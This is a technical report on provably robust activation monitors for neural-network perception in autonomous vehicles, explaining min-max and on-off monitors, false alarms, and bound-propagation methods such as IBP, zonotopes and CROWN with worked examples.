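# Provably robust activation monitors built with bound propagation

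## Activation monitors and their false alarms

An activation monitor is a program that runs beside a trained neural network and raises a warning when the network's internal values differ from those it produced on its training data. Engineers study such monitors mainly for perception in safety-critical machines, especially cars that use a neural network to find pedestrians, lanes and other vehicles in camera images. These networks return an answer even for images unlike anything in their training data, often with high confidence. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that the true positions of objects are unavailable at runtime, so a monitor can catch errors only indirectly. It can compare several sensors, apply physical laws, or test whether the output stays consistent over time. An activation monitor instead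 checks the internal values that led to the output.

The monitors in this report come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Each keeps a compact record that is guaranteed to contain everything the network produced on its training data. This guarantee appeals to people who must certify a vehicle, but it covers only the training inputs, not inputs close to them.

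### The network and the monitored layer

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. If $g^i$ is the function that layer $i$ computes, the whole network with $n$ layers is the composition

$$\mathcal{G} = g^n \circ g^{n-1} \circ \dots \circ g^1 .$$

The input is a list of $d_0$ numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and layer $i$ outputs $d_i$ numbers, one per neuron. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the values it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which keeps positive values and replaces all others with zero. The monitor is built after training has set the weights, so $\mathcal{G}$ is a fixed function throughout.

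The monitor checks a single layer $k$, called the monitored layer. The first $k$ layers together form the function $\mathcal{G}^k$. For an input $v$, the feature vector $\mathcal{G}^k(v)$ lists the values of all $d_k$ neurons at layer $k$, and $\mathcal{G}^k_j(v)$ is its $j$-th entry. Layers $l$ through $k$ together form the function $\mathcal{G}^{l \to k}$.

Engineers usually monitor a layer close to the output. Cheng (2020) explains in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* that late neurons represent high-level features, whereas no compact set can usefully describe raw pixels. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) explicitly assumes that inputs produce similar values at late layers if they belong to the same class and different values otherwise. Everything a monitor can detect depends on this assumption, which has not been proven.

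### Two ways to record activations

The min-max monitor stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Construction starts with $L_j = \infty$ and $U_j = -\infty$ for every neuron $j$, and then goes through the training set once. For each training input $v$ it computes the feature vector and updates

$$L_j \leftarrow \min(L_j,\ \mathcal{G}^k_j(v)), \qquad U_j \leftarrow \max(U_j,\ \mathcal{G}^k_j(v)).$$

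The resulting intervals $[L_j, U_j]$ form a box in the space of feature vectors. At runtime the monitor computes the feature vector of the new input and warns if any neuron's value is below its $L_j$ or above its $U_j$. The monitor stores $2d_k$ numbers, regardless of the size of the training set. Two groups developed this design independently at about the same time, one because it needed the box as an assumption in a proof about the later layers.

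*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) introduced the slightly older on-off monitor for ReLU layers, where a neuron is either active or suppressed. Each neuron has a threshold $c_j$, which is often zero but can also be the neuron's average value in training. The monitor stores a set $\mathcal{M}$ of binary words, which starts empty. Each training input $v$ adds a word with $b_j = 1$ where $\mathcal{G}^k_j(v) > c_j$ and $b_j = 0$ elsewhere. At runtime the monitor computes the word for the new input and warns if $\mathcal{M}$ does not contain it.

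A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible words, so it matters how $\mathcal{M}$ is stored. The usual choice is a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph in which each node tests one bit and sends the query along one of two edges until it reaches "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram merges identical subgraphs and omits any test whose result makes no difference. A query follows a single path, so it takes at most one step per monitored neuron. However, the diagram can grow too large to be practical. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the practical limit at around 200 bits and monitor only a selection of neurons in large layers. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory, with 8 GB available, while building an on-off monitor for a layer of 84 neurons.

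A toy network from Henzinger and colleagues illustrates both records. At a layer with two neurons, the five training inputs of one class produce the feature vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The min-max record is the box $[0, 0.04] \times [0.27, 0.39]$. An on-off record with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.35 reduces the five vectors to three distinct words, 10, 00 and 01. The BDD for these words needs two tests. It accepts immediately if the first bit is 0, and otherwise accepts only if the second bit is 0.

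Practical monitors often keep a separate record for each output class, built only from correctly classified training inputs, and may use several boxes for one class. These variations don't change the argument, so from here on we assume one record for the whole layer.

### What a warning proves

A monitor's accepted set is the set of feature vectors or words on which it raises no warning. This set contains the abstract value (the feature vector or the word) of every training input used to build it, so the monitor never warns on those inputs. Henzinger and colleagues state this as a proposition about boxes, and the same argument covers words. It follows that a warning proves that no training input has the same abstract value as the new input. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka call this a sure guarantee and contrast it with the probabilistic statements of statistical detectors, which depend on test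 data that may not resemble conditions on the road.

Silence proves much less. In the toy example the box contains its corner (0.04, 0.39), although no training input came near it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs that are merely close to the training data. Raising every pixel of a training image by one grey level out of 256 produces an image that no human would see as different, but the proposition doesn't apply to it because the construction loop never processed it. Each change is tiny, but a weighted sum over thousands of pixels can add the changes up, and later layers can amplify the result.

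In the min-max monitor, every stored bound is a neuron's value on some training input, so that input sits exactly on a face of the box. Any change that pushes the neuron further outwards triggers a warning, except at a lower bound of zero after a ReLU, where the neuron cannot go lower. In the toy example, the vector (0.05, 0.30) is only 0.01 from a recorded one but falls outside the box. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, describe the accepted region as the set of all inputs whose features land in the box. This region always contains the training inputs, but the construction sets no minimum distance between them and its edge.

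On-off monitors have the same problem at their thresholds. If the second neuron in the toy example moves from 0.33 to 0.36 while the first stays at 0.02, the word changes from 10 to 11, which is not in the record, so the monitor rejects the vector. The box accepts this vector but rejects (0.05, 0.30), which the on-off monitor accepts.

In a ReLU network with thresholds at zero, all inputs in one polyhedral region share the same pattern of active neurons, and therefore the same word. A proposition in *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) establishes that these patterns are locally stable, so an input strictly inside its region has some neighbourhood with the same word. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the distance to the region's edge, which can be arbitrarily small. The edge can also be closer than the decision boundary, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear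 Regions* (2018) illustrates, so a bit can flip while the network's answer stays the same. The chance that at least one bit flips grows with the number of neurons. If a slight change flipped each of 40 bits independently with a probability of 1%, about a third of all images would get a different word. Not every changed word is new to the record, but in a sparse record many will be.

### False alarms, missed detections and the road

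A false alarm is a warning on an input within the intended operating conditions, called the operational design domain. A missed detection is the absence of a warning on an input outside that domain. Enlarging the set the monitor accepts can only remove warnings, so it may reduce false alarms but increase missed detections.

Researchers count a monitor's errors in different ways. Henzinger and colleagues record a false positive when the monitor rejects a correct prediction and a false negative when it accepts a wrong one. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, also favour evaluation by wrong predictions, because an input's resemblance to the training data does not determine whether it is safe. Cheng counts errors by operating conditions, which suits a monitor whose guarantee concerns resemblance to the training data rather than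 the correctness of the output. This also matches the convention of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors of out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the training data), under which a blurry picture of a dog is still in-distribution if dogs are among the classes the network was trained on.

The false-alarm rate depends on which rule is used. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka built on-off monitors for two image classifiers and tested them on validation images, which are labelled images held back from training. Without enlargement, the monitor for handwritten digits flagged 7.66% of the images, and the monitor for the stop sign in a German traffic-sign dataset flagged 32.92%. The networks misclassified only 1.19% and 3.27%, respectively. Roughly nine in ten flagged images had received the right label, so those warnings were false by the rule of wrong predictions. By the rule of operating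 conditions, practically all the warnings were false, because the validation images came from the same source as the training images.

False alarms arise partly because the training set is finite. If a monitor has seen $n$ inputs and a new one comes from the same distribution, then by symmetry each of the $n+1$ inputs is equally likely to hold the highest value of a given neuron. The new input therefore exceeds the old maximum with a probability of at most $1/(n+1)$, and the same bound applies to falling below the minimum. For a layer of $d_k$ neurons, the chance of a min-max warning is then at most $2d_k/(n+1)$. With 84 neurons, this gives 0.28% for 60,000 training inputs but almost 17% for 1,000. The actual rate could exceed these bounds because the network was fitted to the recorded inputs and may behave differently on new ones. The dependence on $n$ agrees with the experience of Henzinger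 and colleagues, who had fewer than 1,000 training images per traffic-sign class and found that too few for their boxes to stabilise. They argue that false warnings disappear once no further input of a known class would enlarge the recorded ranges, but a finite training set does not guarantee that this point has been reached.

Changes in lighting break the assumption that the distribution stays the same. Ferreira and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the appearance of inputs but not in their meaning, and note that training data for outdoor perception cannot cover all weather and light. Covariate shift also affects other kinds of detector. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concludes that leading methods easily mistake covariate-shifted images for out-of-distribution ones, and in *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) every detector tested responded to corruptions such as altered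 brightness and contrast.

Cheng found on a laboratory race track that the training data was sufficient for the perception network, but tiny changes in light during the day caused false alarms from the monitor. Earlier designs addressed false alarms by widening the monitor's record with a fixed buffer or a number of tolerated bit flips, using validation data as a guide. Cheng judged this insufficient because the randomness lies in the data collection process itself. He does not explain this further, but a validation set is another finite sample, usually from the same recording sessions, and it adds more isolated points to the record. It can show that a buffer was wide enough for the validation images, but not that the buffer covers a training image taken in the morning when the light changes by the afternoon.

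He also gives a 1% false-alarm rate as an example of what would be unacceptable for autonomous driving, without deriving the figure. A rough calculation supports him. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan use a perception module that handles ten frames a second as a realistic example. At that speed, 1% means 360 false warnings an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives one false alarm per hour as an example of a rate relevant to deployment, which would be about 0.003% of frames if each false alarm lasted a single frame. Neighbouring frames look alike, so false warnings tend to cluster and there would be fewer than 360 separate events an hour, but still far more than one. Cheng expects the car to respond to a warning with reduced functions or a cautious manoeuvre, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in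 Automated Driving* (2025) counts unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability.

The remedy for a false alarm depends on how far the feature vector lies outside the box. When it lies far outside, Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the training data had a gap, which calls for more data. When it lies just outside, the box is too tight. For these near misses, Cheng proposes storing, for each training input, bounds on all the activations reachable from a small neighbourhood of that input, instead of the single point that the input itself produces.

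## Bounding the activations reachable from a neighbourhood

The neighbourhood of a training input is a box. Its size is the perturbation radius $\Delta$, the largest change allowed in each coordinate. The change can occur in the input itself or in the output of an early layer, so the definition also names a perturbed layer $k_p$, with $k_p = 0$ standing for the input. If we write $\mathcal{G}^0(v) = v$, the neighbourhood of a training input $v$ contains every vector $w$ that satisfies

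$$|w_j - \mathcal{G}^{k_p}_j(v)| \le \Delta \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, d_{k_p}.$$

The remaining layers turn each $w$ into a feature vector. All these feature vectors together form the reachable set $\mathcal{R}(v)$, which usually has a complicated shape. Cheng therefore asks only for a perturbation estimate, which consists of two numbers $l_j$ and $u_j$ for each monitored neuron such that

$$l_j \le \mathcal{G}^{k_p+1 \to k}_j(w) \le u_j \quad \text{for every } w \text{ in the neighbourhood}.$$

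An interval is sound if it contains every activation value reachable from the neighbourhood, even if it is wider than necessary.

Sampling the neighbourhood does not produce sound bounds. If every pixel of a 28 by 28 image may change by one grey level up or down, the neighbourhood contains up to $3^{784}$ images, or about $10^{374}$, so the range found by sampling is almost always narrower than the true range. SobolBox, which searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, has this limitation. Its developer describes its bounds as under-approximations and the proofs based on them as unsound in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks.

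Computing the exact range is possible in principle but takes a lot of computation. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that finding the exact minimum of a network's output margin over such a box is NP-hard, and that programs that do so take exponential time in the worst case. Finding the exact range of a monitored neuron is the same kind of problem. Practical methods instead compute sound bounds that are somewhat too wide, and they differ in how loose the bounds are and how much computation they need.

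### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes one interval per neuron through the layers. Consider an affine layer $y = Wx + b$, and describe each input interval by its centre $\mu_j$ and its radius $r_j$. Every possible input then has the form $x_j = \mu_j + \delta_j$ with $|\delta_j| \le r_j$, and neuron $i$ has the value

$$y_i = (W\mu + b)_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

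The sum is largest when each $\delta_j$ has size $r_j$ and the same sign as $W_{ij}$, which makes it $\sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j$. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value. The new centres and radii are therefore

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) use this form of the rule in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. It also covers convolutions, which are affine layers with many shared and zero weights.

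An activation function $\sigma$ that never decreases, such as ReLU or the sigmoid, maps the interval $[l, u]$ to $[\sigma(l), \sigma(u)]$, because its output is smallest at $l$ and largest at $u$. The next layer's bounds use this interval's centre, $(\sigma(l) + \sigma(u))/2$, and radius, $(\sigma(u) - \sigma(l))/2$.

A small network shows what goes wrong when these steps follow one another. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two output neurons, which we take as the monitored layer:

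$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad z_1 = h_1 - h_2, \quad z_2 = h_1 + h_2 - 1.7 .$$

The training input $x = (1.0, 0.5)$ produces $h = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $z = (1.0, 0.3)$. Now let both inputs vary by $\Delta = 0.1$. All the weights of the first layer are 1 or −1, so each ReLU receives a value with radius $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. The two intervals are $[1.3, 1.7]$ and $[0.3, 0.7]$. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. In the second layer the radii add up again, to $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$, and IBP arrives at

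$$z_1 \in [0.6,\ 1.4], \qquad z_2 \in [-0.1,\ 0.7].$$

Neither ReLU changes its input within the neighbourhood, so $z_1 = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$ and $z_2 = 2x_1 - 1.7$. The exact ranges are $[0.8, 1.2]$ for $z_1$ and $[0.1, 0.5]$ for $z_2$, half as wide as the IBP intervals.

The excess arises because $h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same inputs, while IBP treats them as if they could vary independently. For $z_1$ to reach 1.4, $h_1$ would have to be 1.7 while $h_2$ is 0.3. But $h_1 = 1.7$ only at $x = (1.1, 0.6)$ and $h_2 = 0.3$ only at $x = (0.9, 0.6)$, so no input gives both. The pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ that occur form a diamond covering half of the box $[1.3, 1.7] \times [0.3, 0.7]$, but IBP passes the whole box to the second layer, including the corners that no input reaches.

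The IBP interval for $z_2$ also contains negative values, although $z_2$ is positive throughout the neighbourhood. An on-off monitor built from this interval with its threshold at zero would therefore have to allow both states, although only "on" is reachable.

Cutting the neighbourhood into pieces and applying IBP to each can tighten the bounds without changing the method. Halving both input intervals gives four pieces, each with a radius of 0.05. The union of their bounds on $z_1$ is $[0.7, 1.3]$, which removes half the excess but takes four times the computation. For an image with 784 pixels, however, halving every interval would produce $2^{784}$ pieces.

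### Keeping the dependence between neurons

Symbolic bound propagation instead carries linear expressions through the layers and converts them to numerical bounds only at the end, so terms that cancel in the network also cancel in the bounds.

A zonotope does this with shared noise terms, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. The example has one noise term per input, so $x_1 = 1.0 + 0.1\epsilon_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.1\epsilon_2$. The first layer gives

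$$h_1 = 1.5 + 0.1\epsilon_1 + 0.1\epsilon_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.5 + 0.1\epsilon_1 - 0.1\epsilon_2 .$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first removes $\epsilon_1$ and leaves $z_1 = 1.0 + 0.2\epsilon_2$. Adding them removes $\epsilon_2$ and leaves $z_2 = 0.3 + 0.2\epsilon_1$. The ranges of these expressions are exact. In two dimensions a zonotope can be a parallelogram, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) attributes its advantage over a box to its slanted shape, which can express a relation between dimensions.

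A star set uses the same kind of expression but also allows linear inequalities between the noise terms, so it can describe any bounded region with flat faces and no dents. This makes a neuron's range harder to find. Instead of adding up the absolute values of the coefficients, as in a zonotope, one has to solve a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) for each bound. In the example the only constraints are $-1 \le \epsilon_i \le 1$, so both methods give the same range.

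Linear relaxation methods, of which DeepPoly and CROWN are the best known, work backwards from the neuron whose bounds are needed. DeepPoly keeps two numbers and two linear expressions for each neuron (*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, 2025). The numbers bound the neuron's value directly, and the expressions bound it in terms of neurons in earlier layers. To find a lower bound for $z_1 = h_1 - h_2$, the method replaces $h_1$ with its lower expression, because its coefficient is positive, and $h_2$ with its upper expression, because its coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only inputs remain, then inserts the input bounds. In the example, this procedure, called back-substitution, produces $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, whose minimum is 0.8.

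*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which also bounds every neuron between two linear functions. CROWN covers tanh, sigmoid and arctan as well as ReLU, and chooses the bounding functions separately for each neuron.

All these methods recover the exact ranges here because every neuron is stable, meaning that its ReLU does not switch between active and inactive within the neighbourhood. The ReLU of a stable neuron either always passes its input on unchanged or always returns zero, and both operations are affine. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) states that in a pure ReLU network DeepPoly loses precision only at unstable neurons, whose bounds lie on both sides of zero. IBP loses precision even when every neuron is stable.

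### When a ReLU is unstable

Raising $\Delta$ to 0.3 makes $h_2$ unstable, because its ReLU input $a = x_1 - x_2$ now ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, while $x_1 + x_2$ stays positive, between 0.9 and 2.1. $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ is not linear on $[-0.1, 1.1]$, so the symbolic methods enclose it between two straight lines.

The upper line connects the two end points of the ReLU curve. For an interval $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, it has the slope $u/(u-l)$ and the intercept $-lu/(u-l)$, as in the formula that Lin and Hong (2026) use in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. With $l = -0.1$ and $u = 1.1$ this becomes

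$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \le \tfrac{11}{12}\,(a + 0.1).$$

The lower line allows more choice. Lin and Hong draw it through the origin with the same slope as the upper line. DeepPoly uses either the constant 0 or the line $a$, which *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) calls DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1. A common rule picks whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Here that area is 0.66 with the constant 0 and 0.06 with $a$, so the rule selects $a$.

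Back-substitution then continues as before. For the lower bound of $z_1$, the upper line replaces $h_2$:

$$z_1 \ge (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{11}{12}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1) = \tfrac{1}{12}x_1 + \tfrac{23}{12}x_2 - \tfrac{11}{120}.$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.35 at $x = (0.7, 0.2)$. For the upper bound, replacing $h_2$ with the lower line $a$ gives $z_1 \le 2x_2 \le 1.6$. The following table compares the results of several methods at $\Delta = 0.3$, rounded to two decimals.

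| Method | Bounds on $z_1$ | Bounds on $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−0.20, 2.10] | [−0.80, 1.50] |
| Linear relaxation with lower line 0 | [0.35, 2.10] | [−0.80, 0.95] |
| Zonotope (parallel lines) | [0.35, 1.64] | [−0.34, 0.95] |
| Linear relaxation with lower line $a$ | [0.35, 1.60] | [−0.30, 0.95] |
| Exact range | [0.40, 1.60] | [−0.30, 0.90] |

The zonotope must use parallel lines because it describes the ReLU's output with one linear expression plus one new noise term. A linear relaxation can give tighter or looser bounds than the zonotope, depending on its lower line. If that line is the constant 0, two of the relaxation's four bounds are no better than those of IBP. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, therefore adjusts the relaxation by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as it can, instead of relying on a fixed rule.

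A star set can impose both lower lines at once. Together with the upper line they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU curve on the interval. In this example the triangle gives the same bounds as the lower line $a$ alone, but with many unstable neurons it can be tighter, since neither lower line is best everywhere. The triangle still does not give the exact lower bound of 0.40, because at $x = (0.7, 0.2)$ the upper line allows $h_2$ to be as large as 0.55, while the ReLU's input and output are both 0.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* describes this limit as a barrier for every method that relaxes each neuron separately. Multi-neuron relaxations overcome this limit by enclosing several ReLUs together.

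Another way past it is to split the problem at the kink. In the example, one case assumes $x_1 \ge x_2$, so $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and $z_1 = 2x_2$ lies in $[0.4, 1.6]$. The other assumes $x_1 \le x_2$, so both inputs must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, $h_2$ is zero, and $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[1.4, 1.6]$. The union of the two cases is the exact range. The calculation must include each case's assumption, because without $x_1 \le x_2$ the second case would allow $z_1$ to reach 2.1. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to an efficient way of including such assumptions in the propagation. Lin and Hong point out that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons split, and they split only neurons that strongly influence the answer.

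### How the looseness of IBP grows

The example has two layers of two neurons each, and IBP doubles the width of its intervals at $\Delta = 0.1$. To find out what happens in larger networks, Mao and colleagues first studied networks without activation functions, where exact ranges are easy to calculate. If every input has radius $\Delta$, the exact radii at the output and the radii from IBP are

$$r_{\text{exact}} = \left|W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}\right| \Delta\mathbf{1}, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = \left|W^{(L)}\right| \cdots \left|W^{(1)}\right| \Delta\mathbf{1},$$

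where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The exact calculation multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative paths from an input to an output can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first. In the example, the paths from $x_1$ to $z_1$ through $h_1$ and $h_2$ have the weights 1 and −1. They cancel exactly in the first formula but add up to 2 in the second.

Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius the tightness. It is 0.5 in the example and 1 when IBP is exact. For two linear layers, they prove that IBP is exact on every input box only if, for each pair of an input and an output, the products of the weights along all the paths between them have the same sign (or are zero). Non-negative weights satisfy this condition but make a network much less expressive. Networks with mixed signs are also severely restricted. If the product of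 the two weight matrices is a $d \times d$ matrix without zeros, only $2d - 1$ of its $d^2$ signs can be chosen freely, or 79 out of 1,600 for 40 inputs and 40 outputs.

Random weights, such as those a network starts with before training, are far from meeting this condition. The exact radius comes from a sum of $d$ terms with random signs, and such sums grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. The IBP radius comes from a sum of $d$ absolute values, which grows in proportion to $d$. For two linear layers with $d$ hidden neurons and independent Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues derive

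$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{d\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}}$$

for the ratio of the expected radii, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. With 500 hidden neurons the ratio is 0.056, so on average IBP intervals are about 18 times too wide. Scaling the weights up or down doesn't change this, because both radii scale alike.

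Depth has a stronger effect, because the ratio falls exponentially with the number of layers. For $L$ layers whose narrowest hidden layer has $d_{\min}$ neurons, the ratio is at most $\tau(d_{\min})^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$. Six linear layers with 500 neurons each would have a ratio of at most $0.056^3$, so IBP would overestimate the radii by a factor of more than 5,000. ReLU raises the ratio only slightly, by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ in a wide two-layer network. Measurements on untrained convolutional networks showed the same decline with width and depth as in the linear case.

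Trained networks matter more for monitoring, but their exact ranges are hard to compute, so Mao and colleagues measured tightness in the limit of a very small neighbourhood, where no ReLU switches and the network is affine. On small image classifiers, they compared this measure with the exact tightness and found relative errors of at most about 2% up to a radius of 0.1 for handwritten digits. They then measured a four-layer convolutional network for small colour photographs. After adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images but no interval bounds, its tightness was 0.001 at a training radius of 2/255 and 0.007 at 8/255. The IBP interval at the output of the network trained at 2/255 is therefore about a thousand times wider than the range it encloses. Training a network specifically for tight bounds can raise the tightness above 0.8, but it lowers accuracy.

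These measurements are for the output layer. The excess can build up over fewer layers if the monitored layer is earlier or the perturbation starts later in the network.

Symbolic methods avoid the part of the excess that comes from lost cancellation, but their relaxation errors also accumulate. Lin and Hong describe this for recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every time step, so an error at an early step feeds into all later ones. The effect depends on the number of unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues put the share of unstable neurons at about 1% for the networks and radii common in research on certified training, much of which uses networks trained for robustness. A perception network trained only for accuracy may well have a larger share.

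### What a bound costs

Building a monitor requires a perturbation estimate for every training input, so the time per estimate matters. At each layer, IBP computes the product $W\mu$, as in an ordinary forward pass, and the product $|W|r$, so an estimate takes about as long as two forward passes. A training step takes about as long as three, because the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass. Computing IBP bounds for the whole training set should therefore take less time than one epoch of training.

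Symbolic methods need more arithmetic than an ordinary run of the network because they multiply matrices by matrices instead of by vectors. In a fully connected network with 100 inputs and ten layers of 100 neurons, an ordinary run needs 100,000 multiplications. A zonotope stores at least 100 noise coefficients for each neuron and needs about nine million multiplications, or 90 ordinary runs, plus more for each unstable neuron. Full back-substitution needs more still, because the relaxation of every layer requires bounds on the values entering it, and each set of bounds requires its own pass back to the input. Counting lower and upper bounds separately, this takes 45 pairs of matrix products, or 90 million multiplications, as many as 900 ordinary runs. Bounding every training example once therefore takes about as much arithmetic as 300 passes through the training set during training. For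 $L$ layers of width $n$, full back-substitution takes $(L-1)\,n$ times the arithmetic of an ordinary run. Graphics processors handle matrix products efficiently, so running time usually grows less than the arithmetic does. Star sets need even more computation if they solve a linear program for each bound.

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) consider both IBP and convex relaxations infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data, because the time and memory they need grow with the size of the network. They agree that convex relaxations usually give tighter bounds than IBP, which is more general.

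The results of the 2026 competition qualify this judgement. Each task consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and the program must either prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Three programs solved all 186 tasks for a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 neurons, five inputs and 13,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 tasks on two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. It also solved all 18 tasks for VGG16, a classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, but some of those tasks changed only a single pixel, which makes them much easier than tasks that change the whole image.

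The entrants used every symbolic method described above. α,β-CROWN uses linear relaxations, PyRAT (third place) uses zonotopes, and NNV (fifth) uses star sets. Vibecheck, the runner-up, combines several of these methods. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best programs compute linear relaxations on graphics processors and systematically split the problem into cases.

A program that succeeds in the competition may still be too slow for building monitors. The 18 VGG16 tasks had a total time limit of six hours, or 20 minutes each on average. At 20 minutes per input, a training set of 60,000 images would take more than two years on one machine. A program in the competition can also stop splitting once its bounds are tight enough to prove the given property, but a perturbation estimate has no such target, and each further split may still tighten the bounds a little.

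A monitor is therefore more likely to use bounds without splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, indicates what these can achieve. It searches for counterexamples, then applies CROWN and the version with adjustable relaxations, and does no splitting. It proved 544 properties in the main part of the competition, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. For malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN could prove, but for the collision-avoidance networks it proved only 54 of 139. It proved none for the image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, but that result means little because the people who set those tasks had removed the ones that CROWN alone could solve.

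A network's parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. One set of tasks includes networks that a program called Relusplitter rewrote to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. SuperSimple proved 28 properties in this set, whereas α,β-CROWN, which can split those neurons into cases, proved 96.

Few entrants rely on plain IBP, so there is less evidence about it. Agate, an unfinished program, combined IBP with splitting the input region. It proved 85 properties of the collision-avoidance networks, more than SuperSimple did, because those networks have only five inputs, few enough to split many times. It proved none for the malware classifiers, which have about 4,000 inputs. Agate had known defects, so this failure may not be due to IBP alone, but it fits the earlier calculation that splitting becomes infeasible with many inputs.

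Cheng names IBP, zonotopes and star sets as suitable for computing the perturbation estimate, and his implementation uses IBP. With IBP, constructing the monitor takes little computation even for a large training set. However, if many layers lie between the perturbation and the monitored layer and the network was not trained for tight bounds, most of the width of the resulting intervals may be overestimation.

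## Building the monitor from bounds

Cheng builds the robust monitor from perturbation estimates instead of feature vectors. The estimate for a training input $v$, written $\mathrm{pe}^{\mathcal{G}}_k(v, k_p, \Delta)$, is the list of sound intervals $[l_j, u_j]$ from the previous section, one for each neuron of the monitored layer $k$. The perturbed layer $k_p$ must come before $k$. If $k_p$ were equal to $k$, no layers would remain to propagate through, and each interval would be the neuron's value plus or minus $\Delta$, as in the fixed buffer of earlier monitors. IBP and star sets both produce sound intervals, but of different widths, so the same network, data and $\Delta$ can lead to different monitors.

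The construction starts from an empty record $\mathcal{M}_0$ and goes through the training set $\mathcal{D}$ once:

$$\text{for each } v \in \mathcal{D}: \quad \mathcal{M} \leftarrow \mathcal{M} \uplus_R \mathrm{ab}_R\big(\mathrm{pe}^{\mathcal{G}}_k(v, k_p, \Delta)\big).$$

The function $\mathrm{ab}_R$ converts the intervals into the form that the monitor stores, and the operator $\uplus_R$ adds the result to the record. Types of monitor differ only in these two and $\mathcal{M}_0$. The order of the training inputs does not affect any of the monitors below, so several machines can share the work, and engineers can add new data later without starting again.

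### The limits of the min-max monitor

For the min-max monitor, $\mathrm{ab}_R$ leaves the intervals as they are, and the merging step becomes

$$L_j \leftarrow \min(L_j,\ l_j), \qquad U_j \leftarrow \max(U_j,\ u_j).$$

After the loop, $L_j$ is the lowest lower bound and $U_j$ the highest upper bound of neuron $j$ over all training inputs.

Suppose the small network from the previous section has a second training input. The original input, $(1.0, 0.5)$, produces $z = (1.0, 0.3)$, and the second, $(1.2, 0.3)$, produces $z = (0.6, 0.7)$. With $\Delta = 0.1$ at the input, three different records are possible.

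| Stored from each training input | Limits for $z_1$ | Limits for $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vector only | [0.6, 1.0] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| Exact bounds | [0.4, 1.2] | [0.1, 0.9] |
| IBP bounds | [0.2, 1.4] | [−0.1, 1.1] |

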